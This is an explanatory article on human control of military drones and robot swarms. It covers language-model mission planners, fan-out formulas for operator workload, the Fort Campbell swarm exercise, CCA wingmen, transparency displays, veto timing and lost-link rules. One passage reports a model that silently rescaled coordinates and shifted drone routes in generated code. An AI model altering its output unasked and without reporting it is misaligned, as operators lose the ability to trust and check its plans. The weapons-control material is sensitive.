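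Execution begins only when the order reaches the aircraft. A soldier who has approved a plan may assume the aircraft has it when only the computer beside her does. DIU's guidance therefore requires a realistic display of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control", Breaking Defense reports. An orchestrator may eventually also have to run without access to remote data centres, which favours small models. Chen and colleagues compared several sizes of Qwen3, an open Chinese model. The version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) successfully broke tasks into steps every time. The 8-billion version, which they used on tablets in the robot trial, succeeded 85 percent of the time, and the 1.7-billion version never did.

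### Four designs tested in 2026

Recent designs differ mainly in what they let the language model write. Majeed and Majid's model writes a behaviour tree, a branching plan of conditions and actions. Chen and colleagues' model writes the steps of each task, but the tasks must follow an order set in temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions such as "always" and "not until". Sautenkov and colleagues' model writes short programs. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) restricts the model to commands with a fixed format, such as "take off" followed by a height.

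| Design | Test | Human participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trees checked by a parser (Majeed and Majid) | 50 commands for simulated robots | None | 72% of plans valid with no example in the prompt, 98% with two |
| Temporal logic with human correction (Chen and colleagues) | Simulations with 40 robots, and a trial with 8 real ones | 18 volunteers in a user study; 3 operators in the robot trial | 96% of tasks completed in simulation, against 76% for the best rival |
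| Code generation (Sautenkov and colleagues) | 255 simulated missions with 1 to 5 drones | None | Incident found in 244 missions (96%) |
| Fixed-format commands (Iannoli and colleagues) | 10 simulated drones, 10 runs per model and mission | None | 0% to 100% of runs successful, depending on model and mission |

These percentages can't be used to rank the designs because they measure different things. Majeed and Majid counted plans in a valid format, and Chen and colleagues counted completed tasks. Sautenkov and colleagues counted a mission as successful if at least one of the reported pictures showed the incident. None of the tests included an enemy who jams the radio or hides.

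A behaviour tree for the bridge might have the aircraft film from above and descend if fog hides the road. The parser, a program that checks whether text follows a set format, rejects any tree with an action outside an approved list. Majeed and Majid's chosen model at first produced valid trees only when the prompt included an example. After training on 2,063 pairs of instructions and trees, it produced valid trees 72 percent of the time without one. The parser stops invalid trees before they reach a robot, so the greater risk is a valid tree that doesn't match the order. For example, one test command told the robots to freeze after reaching a target, but a tree that froze them before they set off could also pass. Majeed and Majid scored the trees on format and on similarity to a reference answer, and left scoring by task success for later work.

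Temporal logic can rule out some of these errors because it controls the order of events. In Chen and colleagues' rescue trial, the rules put injured people before major fires, and major fires before minor ones. At the bridge, a similar rule could forbid the first aircraft from leaving until the second has the bridge in view.

Human correction greatly improved Chen and colleagues' results. Without it, the quality of the plans, judged against experts' solutions, fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from about 98 to 57. Planning took 15.2 seconds with correction and 2.5 seconds without it. In an 11-minute simulation, one operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds, most often to identify or verify objects that the robots had found. Real robots were tested on a model industrial site of 16 by 14 metres, where a motion-capture system helped locate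 them. They completed every task, with about 50 operator inputs per trial.

Generated code can do things nobody asked for. In an early version of Sautenkov and colleagues' system, one model silently rescaled the coordinates and shifted every drone's route. The researchers moved the route calculation into a fixed function that the model can call but not rewrite. In the final version, 5 of the 11 failures occurred because the model had placed no waypoint near the incident. In the other 6, a drone flew over the incident but its recognition software did not report it. Successful missions returned a median of 37 pictures, and typically about a third of those from the house-fire missions didn't show the fire. A soldier who wants one warning before dawn would need software that groups and ranks such reports.

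Fixed formats prevent malformed commands, but the model can still choose the wrong command or stop too early. In Iannoli and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 often flew the drones to the right places and then failed to land and disarm them all. Another mission was to irrigate a field if the average humidity was below 57 percent or the average temperature above 30 degrees. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90 percent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 percent. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it should have.

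The instruction was unambiguous, and a line of ordinary code would have applied it correctly every time. These models are about a year old, and their successors will probably do better. Sautenkov and colleagues used newer models, all of which completed the planning procedure in every mission. But their system also handled the geometry outside the models, so the improvement is not due to the models alone.

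### How orders go wrong, and what catches the errors

Speech recognition may confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", particularly near gunfire or engines. According to Breaking Defense, voice control is probably the hardest part of the orchestrator competition. Majeed and Majid recommend testing with different accents and background noise, since results from clean recordings may not carry over. If the wrong number is an altitude the aircraft can fly at, a rule check will not flag it. The soldier can still catch the error when the system reads the order back, if the soldier can hear it over the noise or see it on a screen.

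An order can be ambiguous even when the software recognizes every word correctly. In "if a lorry leaves the village for the bridge, watch it", the last word could mean the lorry or the bridge. People and language models usually settle this from context, but a model may give no sign that the order had another possible meaning. Software can ask for clarification only if it detects the ambiguity. One way to detect it is to generate several interpretations of the order and compare the resulting plans. If one plan is to follow the lorry and another is to stay at the bridge, the soldier needs to choose between them.

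The same words can also produce different plans, because language models usually select their output partly at random. Iannoli and colleagues started each set of ten runs with identical instructions and drone positions. DeepSeek V3.2 completed the area-coverage mission in six of its ten runs, so a successful rehearsal would have been a poor guide to the next attempt. A unit can avoid this variation by saving the approved plan and reusing it instead of repeating the instruction, which in effect makes the plan a new play. Saving the plan does not help if the software replans in flight, because the soldier approved only the original plan.

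The hardest errors to detect are in valid plans that do not match what the speaker meant. If a soldier orders an aircraft to watch a bridge overnight, circling low over it all night would satisfy every part of the order, but would also show the enemy which crossing the soldier's company cares about. The soldier never mentioned secrecy, and any order leaves many such assumptions unstated. A rule check would miss the problem because it compares the plan only with written rules, and none of them covers secrecy.

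| Failure | Rule check | Read-back of the plan | Plan shown on a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | Only if the plan becomes impossible or breaks a rule | Usually | If the word affects a place or route |
| Ambiguous reference | Rarely | If it names the object | Usually, if the object has a position |
| Different plans from the same words | Only plans that break a rule | If it includes the part that changed | If the route or position changed |
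| Valid plan with the wrong meaning | Only if a rule covers the missing assumption | If it mentions the relevant detail | If the problem is visible on the map |

The read-back and the map both depend on a person paying attention. Sautenkov and colleagues had no human participants, and they say the first question for a user study is whether operators would catch errors at these points. Errors are harder to catch in a long read-back, because the one wrong detail sits among many correct ones. It therefore helps to start with what the software had to infer, such as "I have taken armour to mean tracked vehicles", and then repeat what the soldier said explicitly.

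### Speech, maps and menus

Speech is most useful when a soldier's hands and eyes are busy. Breaking Defense points out that most people talk faster than they type, and that troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. But processing an order also takes time. Transcription took four or five seconds in Majeed and Majid's tests, and Chen and colleagues' system needed an average of 30 seconds to react to each task. A practised operator might make the five selections for "Airfield Denial" in that time. For "stop" or "come back", a button or a fixed phrase that bypasses the language model makes more sense.

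Touching a map is a better way to specify a place than speaking. A soldier who touches the road bridge gives the software its position directly and rules out the railway bridge, whereas the software could mishear any digit of a spoken grid reference. Speech is better for conditions and exceptions. "Tell me if armour crosses, unless it's the two recovery vehicles we expect at three" is easy to say, but a menu can express it only if a designer foresaw that kind of exception. The soldier could combine the two methods by touching the bridge and saying "watch this until dawn", and the competition's mix of voice, text and touch would allow such orders.

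The orchestrator's sponsors hope that an ordinary service member could use it without special training. Chen and colleagues' user study gives this hope some support. Among its 18 volunteers, the 15 without relevant expertise cut their planning time from 101 seconds by hand to 48 seconds with the system. However, the whole group's success rate rose with practice, from 59 percent to 78 and then 88 percent. The three experts intervened more often than the others and ended up with better plans, scoring 9.8 against 9.0, though three people are a very small sample. The interface also combined typed text with dragging tasks, marking regions on a map and remote steering, so the study does not isolate the effect of plain language. It does suggest that users of such a system still need skill to recognise a bad plan.

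Menus also help train operators, because a screen like the Playbook's shows which orders are possible. A new operator giving spoken orders has no such list, and so may ask for something the aircraft cannot do, or never discover that it can hand over to a second aircraft before its battery runs out.

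## How many machines one person can direct

Each order takes some of an operator's time, whether she gives it by menu, map or voice, and every machine eventually needs another order. The number of machines one person can direct effectively at once, which researchers call fan-out, therefore depends on how long each machine can operate without her attention. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe robots as leverage for a person's attention and give an equation for how many robots that attention can cover.

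### The basic formula

Suppose the soldier at the river has several small aircraft, each searching its own patch of woodland on the far bank. An aircraft can search for 90 seconds before it finds something its software cannot handle, such as a shape under the trees that might be a vehicle. The soldier then needs 15 seconds to look at the picture, decide what it shows and send the aircraft on. The 90 seconds are the neglect time, how long a machine performs acceptably without its operator's attention. The 15 seconds are the interaction time.

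Each aircraft goes through a cycle of 105 seconds, and needs the soldier for 15 of them. She can fit seven such periods into one cycle, because 105 ÷ 15 = 7. When she finishes with one aircraft, it works alone for 90 seconds, just long enough for her to deal with six others before it needs her again. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

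Under direct control, the neglect time is close to zero, so the formula gives one machine per operator. Search software that could run for 180 seconds without help would raise the soldier's limit from 7 to 13. An interface that halved the interaction time would do the same.

With seven aircraft, however, the soldier never gets a break. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard she should direct four aircraft, which would keep her busy 57 percent of the time, or at most five (71 percent).

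### Time that machines spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the soldier attends to each aircraft the moment it needs her. In practice, two aircraft may need her at once, and one has to queue. She may also fail to notice that an aircraft needs her at all. Cummings and Mitchell add these delays together as waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft waits 15 seconds per cycle, the soldier can direct at most 4 aircraft instead of 7, because 90 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 4.

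This method is stricter than it looks because it counts the time an aircraft spends waiting as if it used the soldier's time. A waiting aircraft actually uses none of it, and with four aircraft she would be handling them for only half of each 120-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait because the aircraft is performing below an acceptable standard and ought to have her attention. They offer the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many machines a person could control.

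Waiting also changes which improvements are most worthwhile. With 15 seconds of waiting per cycle, doubling the neglect time raises the limit from 4 to 7, but halving the interaction time raises it only to 5. A faster interface would probably also shorten the queues, so the gain might be somewhat larger. But a faster interface would do little to help an aircraft whose problem the soldier has not noticed.

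Cummings and Mitchell found that unnoticed problems were the main cause of delay in their experiment. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four identical simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Waiting caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting caused by queues. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area.

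The study tested four versions of the planning software. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with this version, counting the waits reduced the calculated fan-out by 36 percent, and with the least effective support it reduced it by 67 percent. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Fern and colleagues suspected that plays had narrowed their participants' attention in a similar way. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

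Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split it into how long a robot can work unattended and how long its operator thinks it can. If the soldier believes that her aircraft can search unattended for only 45 seconds, she will check each one twice as often as necessary, and the basic formula gives her 4 machines instead of 7. If she believes they can search unattended for 180 seconds, an aircraft may be in difficulty for 90 seconds before she checks it. When they tested their model, Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

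### Machines that work as a group

Cummings and Mitchell's formula applies to identical vehicles that work independently and each need the operator's attention separately. A coordinated group does not meet these conditions, which both helps and hurts the operator.

The soldier can direct more aircraft when several of them share one order. If she directed 100 aircraft one at a time, at 15 seconds each, each aircraft would have to run for almost 25 minutes without her. But if one 15-second order can direct ten aircraft, and each group of ten can work alone for 90 seconds, the basic formula gives seven groups, or 70 aircraft. Software that automatically replaces aircraft when their batteries run low removes another reason to interrupt her.

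Trouble also spreads more easily in a group. An aircraft that stops in a narrow street blocks those behind it, and a failed radio mast can cut off every machine at once. The formula uses average times, which are a poor guide when long quiet periods alternate with moments when thirty machines need help at the same time. The groups may also depend on one another. If the aircraft searching the near end of a street fail, the rovers due to drive down it may need new orders too.

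The number of machines therefore says less about an operator's work than the number of separate decisions they require.

### The swarm at Fort Campbell

In November 2021 one person directed a swarm of about a hundred robots at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training in urban combat. This was during the sixth and last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme on robot swarms run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied the swarm of the team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN, one of two that competed. Their employers, Oregon State University and SIFT, the company where Miller worked, were part of that team.

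The swarm consisted of small quadcopters and wheeled rovers that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. Its mission was to search the town for intelligence, use this to find a high-value target, and secure the target. Two commanders generally took turns, each running the swarm alone for a shift. They had worked on the project since 2017, helped develop the system, and used its interface for several hours a week.

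The commander stood in a room with no view of the robots. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge or shrink with hand controllers. When the commander pointed at a robot, a symbol showed its battery level, radio contact, equipment and current task.

Most of the commander's orders were plays, which the team called tactics. Before each mission the team combined these tactics into a plan with several phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The first phase usually sent robots to look at the outsides of buildings, and later phases acted on what those robots had found. The commander could also call extra plays, for example by pointing at a building and choosing "Surveil". A program called the dispatcher then picked nearby robots with suitable cameras, and each robot planned its own route.

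The figure of 100 in the title includes simulated robots. In the main shifts with a single commander, the team had between 81 and 93 real robots, and simulated ones took the total above 100. On 16 November, when DARPA had invited distinguished visitors, the commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. These figures count every robot that took part, so fewer may have been active at any one moment. For the shift with 140 real robots, two commanders divided the team's half of the town.

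### What overloaded the commanders

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software turned these measurements into a workload estimate, and estimates of 60 or above counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, or about 3.1 percent, though Adams and colleagues report 3.2.

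The average conceals large differences between shifts:

| Shift | Vehicles | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 14 November, 08:00 | Up to 93 real, plus simulated | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated added later | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Up to 81 real and 125 simulated, with repeated network failures | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
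| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real and 50 simulated, two commanders | 0 of 1,046 (one commander measured) |

The same person commanded the first two shifts in the table, and their rate of overload was far higher when they directed 26 simulated vehicles from a hotel conference room. The comparison is rough, because the team had no speech measurements on 11 November and used an average from a model instead. Still, the number of vehicles clearly explains little of the variation in overload.

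The work the commanders had to do with the vehicles mattered more. During the 35 minutes when the visitors were present, 16.2 percent of the estimates showed overload. The team wanted to launch everything at once and keep as many robots moving as possible, so robots blocked one another above and around the launch area. Normally the commander would have waited for the robots to clear the blockages on their own, but with visitors watching, the commander issued new orders early to clear them and launch more robots. After the visitors left, the share of estimates showing overload fell to 4.7 percent.

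Choosing robots one at a time was another cause, and both commanders complained about it. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated robots, the dispatcher assigned both kinds to the same tasks. The commander had to pick out the simulated quadcopters by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew on the ground. One commander described feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher to choose. Placing a rover within about two feet of an object was also slow because the display showed only approximate positions.

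The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on 17 November, when the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to give orders to simulated robots through a system that kept breaking down. At another point, the display lagged at least half a minute behind the robots, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said. Even when the network worked, it could be hard to tell what had happened to the robots. On 16 November, the commander spent more than three and a half minutes in overload while working out how many were still active, how many the "enemy" had disabled and how many needed new batteries.

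In nearly all these cases, the commander had to take over work meant for the software. The plans and the dispatcher allowed one person to direct a large swarm, but when they failed, the swarm's size made it much harder to take over. Talking to colleagues also added to the commander's workload, particularly when one of them switched rapidly between asking for information and new tasks.

### Limits of the exercise

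Printed tags, similar to large barcodes, stood in for enemies, civilians, explosives and items of intelligence. A robot read each tag with its camera and looked up what it represented, so nobody had to judge from a blurred image whether a person was armed. Some tags had radio beacons that could disable a robot, but the tags did not move or hide. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or live video that the commander had to check, could increase the workload. The team had tried live video outdoors in earlier exercises and found it of little use because the pictures were poor and the radio link was limited.

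The team also could not measure visual workload, probably the main burden for someone watching a hundred moving symbols, because the headset had no eye tracker. For this part of the workload figures, it used a fixed average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. That average cannot show the moments when there was too much to see, so the true rate of overload may have been higher. But stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort, which would make the rate look too high. Four of the twelve measured shifts used only simulated vehicles.

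Both commanders were developers with years of practice, and nobody compared them with ordinary soldiers. They also relied on other people, who watched for accidents, replaced batteries, operated the dispatcher and walked among the disabled quadcopters with a device that revived them. The exercise shows that one trained person can give the orders for a swarm of about a hundred machines, but an army will still need a crew to run it.

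### From the command room to the cockpit

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct far fewer machines, but to do it while flying. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed fighters designed to take direction from a pilot in another aircraft. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the service has ordered two designs into production and plans to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032.

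In reported tests, each F-22 pilot has controlled one uncrewed aircraft. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes a flight over Nevada on 21 October 2025 in which the pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a later test in which the pilot could adjust the MQ-20's waypoints, and could also tell it to patrol an area or engage a simulated threat. The patrol order matters for fan-out because a patrol can occupy an aircraft for much longer than a waypoint change, giving the pilot a longer neglect time.

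In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a CCA, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, in flight for the first time. The pilot gave "high-level tactical directives", according to an Air Force statement quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The Fury's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed and uncrewed fighters had flown together that summer, but the pilots had not controlled the uncrewed aircraft.

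A month later, CCAs flew in formation with one another for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using software called Hivemind (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). If such software proves reliable, a pilot could give one order to a whole formation, as the commanders at Fort Campbell did with groups of robots. Four CCAs are now taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

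The Air Force has not publicly settled on how many CCAs one pilot should direct. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter, according to Trevithick. If each interaction takes 15 seconds and no aircraft has to wait, the basic formula gives a required neglect time of 30 seconds for three aircraft and 105 seconds for eight. If each aircraft also waits 15 seconds per cycle, the required times double to 60 and 210 seconds. These figures assume that the pilot has nothing else to do.

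### Too much data

Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, said after the October 2025 flight that pilots of single-seat aircraft could command drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". But on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a military training and simulation conference that operators were already under too much mental load to do everything the service needed. He warned that once the Air Force connects all its aircraft and sensors, it could "risk drowning people in the data".

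The fan-out formula only partly covers the problem Cropsey described. It counts the time an operator spends dealing with a machine that needs help. But a wingman that needs no help still sends the pilot radar contacts, its position and its fuel state, and the pilot has to work out which of these matter. Three wingmen could therefore overload a pilot even if none of them needed help.

He wants combat decisions to be largely intuitive, and compared the ideal system to a mobile phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use. The comparison works for giving orders, since a pilot can touch a symbol on a tablet and choose "patrol". It is less convincing for the information the pilot gets back. A simple display has to leave things out, and if it leaves out that a wingman is running low on fuel, the pilot won't notice the problem. Unnoticed problems of this kind caused most of the waiting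 in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation.

Cropsey gave no measurements, so his warning does not establish whether the limit is two aircraft or eight. It still carries some weight, because he is responsible for buying the aircraft and has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. He also recommended making the mistakes in simulators before risking lives in the air. In a simulator, the Air Force could vary the number of wingmen while keeping the enemy's behaviour the same. The weather and the failing network made that impossible at Fort Campbell.

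### Directing wingmen under threat

The swarm commander's only job was to direct the swarm. A fighter pilot directing wingmen also has to fly an aircraft, watch its sensors, talk on the radio and avoid being shot down. Suppose these other tasks take two-thirds of the pilot's attention. In the example with 90 seconds of neglect and 15 of interaction, the pilot would have 35 seconds of each 105-second cycle for the wingmen, enough to direct two instead of seven.

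Even if that calculation holds for a quiet patrol, it overestimates how many aircraft the pilot can direct in a fight, because it averages the pilot's attention over time. A missile attack may take all of that attention for a minute, and every wingman that needs help has to wait. The wingmen are also more likely to need help then, because the same enemy threatens them and their orders may depend on where the pilot is flying.

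Some decisions also stay with the pilot no matter how good the software becomes. At Fort Campbell, recognising a tag was enough to trigger a robot's response, but a CCA may not decide by itself to fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". If four wingmen each find a target within the same few seconds, the pilot has four decisions to make, and each may require checking what the target is and whether friendly aircraft are nearby. Rushing these checks would let the pilot decide faster but risk approving a bad shot.

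The commanders at Fort Campbell had both hands free and could give the display their full attention, but a pilot who uses a tablet has to look down at it and take a hand off the aircraft's controls. This is hardest to do during violent manoeuvres. Voice commands would avoid the problem, but transcription may be too slow for air combat.

The pilot has some advantages too. Three jets are easier to keep track of than a hundred quadcopters, and a CCA may be able to work for longer without help than a cheap robot with a battery life of 10 to 20 minutes. The pilot can also give some orders before the fight begins, such as what each wingman should do if the pilot stops responding. In a two-seat aircraft, a second crew member could concentrate on directing the wingmen while the pilot flies. The Air Force will start with the F-22, which has one seat, but D'Urso reports that it is also considering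 the F-15E and F-15EX, which have two.

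## What the machine reports, and what it does when it cannot

A pilot with three wingmen, or a soldier with one aircraft over a bridge, stops steering to do other work, and so is often looking elsewhere when the situation changes. A soldier who looks back at her screen after twenty minutes might find the aircraft north of the bridge and eighty metres lower. It may have descended below fog, made room for another aircraft or developed a fault, but its symbol on the map looks the same in all three cases.

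### Losing track of a machine that steers itself

A person steering an aircraft learns about its situation by steering. An operator who has just corrected for a gust knows that the wind is rising, and one who moved the aircraft north remembers doing it and why. A supervisor learns these things only if the display shows them.

For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems to find out what a display for supervising autonomous systems should contain. Crews at the time monitored vehicles and sensors, but future supervisors would have to monitor goals, tasks and the status of several missions at once, with no more attention or memory than those crews had. Cook and Smallman point out that adding a program to watch the automation gives the supervisor another program to watch.

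Chan (2017) writes in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* that a supervisor "on the loop" has to evaluate the machine's recommendations, diagnose problems and know when to reject a wrong decision. Position, height and fuel state are not enough for any of these tasks. The soldier also needs to know what the low aircraft's goal was before she can diagnose the problem, and why it chose its action before she can sensibly overrule it.

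### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how well a machine shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. In 2014, US Army researcher Jessie Chen (not the Chen of the swarm trial with human correction) and her colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which treats these as three levels of transparency.

The first level covers current actions and plans. At the bridge, the display might show that aircraft two is descending to 80 metres to keep the road in view. The second level gives the reasoning, in this case that fog hid the road from 160 metres and that the clearer view from the east would have meant flying over the village. The third level predicts the outcome, preferably with an estimate of uncertainty, such as a 70 percent chance of a clear view until 04:30, when the battery will force a handover.

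*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested these levels on people who commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through a computer. For each mission, a planning program recommended a first- and a second-choice plan. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Participants did eight missions at each of three settings, which showed progressively more of the program's reasoning and predictions.

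Anyone who accepted every first choice would have been right five times out of eight without reading the display. The experiment therefore had to measure both how often people accepted good plans and how often they rejected bad ones. Performance improved as transparency increased, while workload and response time did not rise. In earlier studies, people with more information had decided better but worked harder and taken longer.

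The reasons probably helped because they also showed what the program had left out. If a route's only justification is travel time and fuel, an operator who has read about an ambush on that road can see that the planner did not account for it. But Mercado and colleagues gave people two finished plans and asked them to choose. They did not test whether people notice that there is something to judge, which the soldier at two in the morning has to do first.

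Two related studies had similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers two interfaces, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for IMPACT, the base-defence station. In user tests, overall performance rose with transparency, and participants' trust better matched how much the software deserved. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), showing uncertainty seemed to make a display less usable, but operators performed better with that display and relied more on its key parts. An army that chose displays by asking soldiers which they liked might therefore buy one that they perform worse with.

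### Reporting by exception

Even a good display is useless while the soldier is looking at something else, and constant messages would take up the attention that delegation was meant to free. In reporting by exception, the machine stays quiet as long as events match the plan and interrupts when they do not. The order determines what counts as an exception. If the approved plan has aircraft two watching the road bridge until 05:40, at least 500 metres from the village, the machine should tell the soldier about a blocked view, a forced detour or a battery that will fail at 04:50.

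Armour on the road bridge is also worth interrupting her for, because the order was to report it. The pontoon bridge upstream does not conflict with anything in the plan, so the aircraft would interrupt her about it only if somebody had written down the assumption behind the order, that armour can cross only at the road bridge.

Lockheed Martin (2025) demonstrated a simple version on two small drones in December 2025. The test simulated several kinds of fuel problem. Within seconds, software at the ground station analysed each one, worked out new plans and showed them to the operator. This is more helpful than a fuel warning alone, because the operator can start by comparing remedies. But the software ran on the ground, so a drone that lost its link would also lose this help.

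Designers have to decide how large a departure must be before it triggers a report. Suppose software checks an aircraft's view once a minute through an eight-hour night and wrongly reports a problem in 1 percent of checks. That makes 480 checks and about five false alarms, which a soldier can tolerate. With ten aircraft she would get 48, or one every ten minutes, and would probably start dismissing them. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay some real ones.

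Silence is also ambiguous, because a crashed aircraft reports no exceptions. The usual solution is for the aircraft to send a short message at regular intervals, and for the soldier's own computer to sound an alarm if one doesn't arrive. The message should confirm both that the radio works and that the task is still going on. "View of bridge clear at 02:10" would do this, but an aircraft could send "operating normally" all night while fog blocked its camera. Each transmission also gives the enemy a chance to locate the aircraft, so a commander who wants it hidden may have to accept longer gaps between messages.

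### Approve, veto, retask, recall

Once a report arrives, the soldier can step in. If the aircraft needs her approval, it waits until she answers, but if she only has a veto, it goes ahead unless she stops it. A soldier too overloaded to respond therefore delays an aircraft that needs her approval, but unintentionally lets one that she can only veto go ahead.

The time available for a veto depends on the machine's speed. If an armed drone flies at 20 metres per second and the soldier needs 5 seconds to notice its message, 10 to study the picture and 1 to press the button, the drone covers 320 metres before she stops it. A veto offered 200 metres from the target would come too late. The automated weapons in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation allowed 30 seconds, or 600 metres at this speed. That is enough for one alert operator with one target, but not if three such messages arrive together.

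An operator can also approve strikes earlier, and several at once. At Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator assigned objectives and authorised effects for three small drones, which hit three separate targets simultaneously. This account comes from the drones' software maker, as reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). An operator who approves strikes before the final approach doesn't have to rush, but decides without the last and closest pictures.

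Retasking an aircraft takes longer than recalling it, because the soldier has to compose a new order and the software has to plan it. With a language model in between, this can take half a minute or more, while recall by button should take only a second or two. But an aircraft five kilometres away, flying at 20 metres per second, still needs more than four minutes to get home, so a useful recall makes it stop what it is doing at once and then turn back.

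### When the link goes

All of this requires a working radio link. Uncrewed aircraft carry rules for losing it, and the main choices are these:

| Rule | What the bridge aircraft does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to its launch point, or to where the link last worked | Leaves the bridge unwatched, and may lead the enemy to the company |
| Loiter | Circles where it is and waits for the link | Uses up its battery inside the jammed area |
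| Continue | Keeps watching under its last order | Acts on an order that may be out of date |
| Abort | Ends the task and lands, or disables itself | Loses the aircraft, perhaps to the enemy |

A sensible instruction uses several of these responses in sequence. The aircraft might ignore a 20-second gap in contact, since hills and trees cause many gaps that short. After two minutes it could keep watching and store its pictures, and at 05:40 it would return home. An armed aircraft might follow the same sequence but make its weapon safe at the first long gap.

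Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point proposes a fuller rule, modelled on commander's intent, in an article for the Modern War Institute. He observes that even autonomous drones usually need a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks without explicit human input. Under his proposal, drones that lose contact revert to key tasks loaded before launch. In his fictional example, a ground unit is looking for enemy systems ranked by importance. Jamming cuts off its drones soon after launch, so they fly in turn to the places where planners expected those systems to be and search with object-recognition software.

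When a drone finds something on the list, it estimates the object's coordinates. It then flies back towards its operator until the link returns, sends the location and receives a new task. If enemy jamming also blocks satellite navigation, the drone finds its way with motion sensors and a map it builds of its surroundings. Corbett says the necessary techniques exist but no military system yet combines them.

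The return trip lets people decide what to do about a target even though they cannot talk to the drone while it searches. But a drone five kilometres inside the jammed area, flying at 20 metres per second, needs about four minutes to bring its report back. In that time, a lorry at 36 kilometres an hour covers two and a half kilometres. Corbett's rule therefore suits a parked radar better than a moving column. It would also leave the bridge unwatched during the trip, unless the second aircraft stayed behind.

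### Authority that ends at a line or an hour

A commander cannot withdraw a permission when the link is down, so she has to set its limits in the order beforehand, usually as a boundary, a time or both. An order might allow an armed aircraft to strike vehicles on the far bank of a river until 04:00, when friendly troops are due to cross. The aircraft can keep watching after that, because the order sets separate limits on watching and striking.

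The aircraft can keep to the limit only as accurately as its clock and navigation allow. If the enemy jams satellite navigation and the aircraft's position estimate may be off by 200 metres, the boundary in its software has to lie 200 metres inside the one on the commander's map. The margin should grow with the error, so the permitted area shrinks the longer the aircraft flies without a position fix. The time limit needs a margin too, because a munition that begins its final dive at 03:59 will strike after the permission has ended. The software must therefore compare the limit with the time of impact, not the time of decision.

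### Ukraine: finishing an attack after jamming

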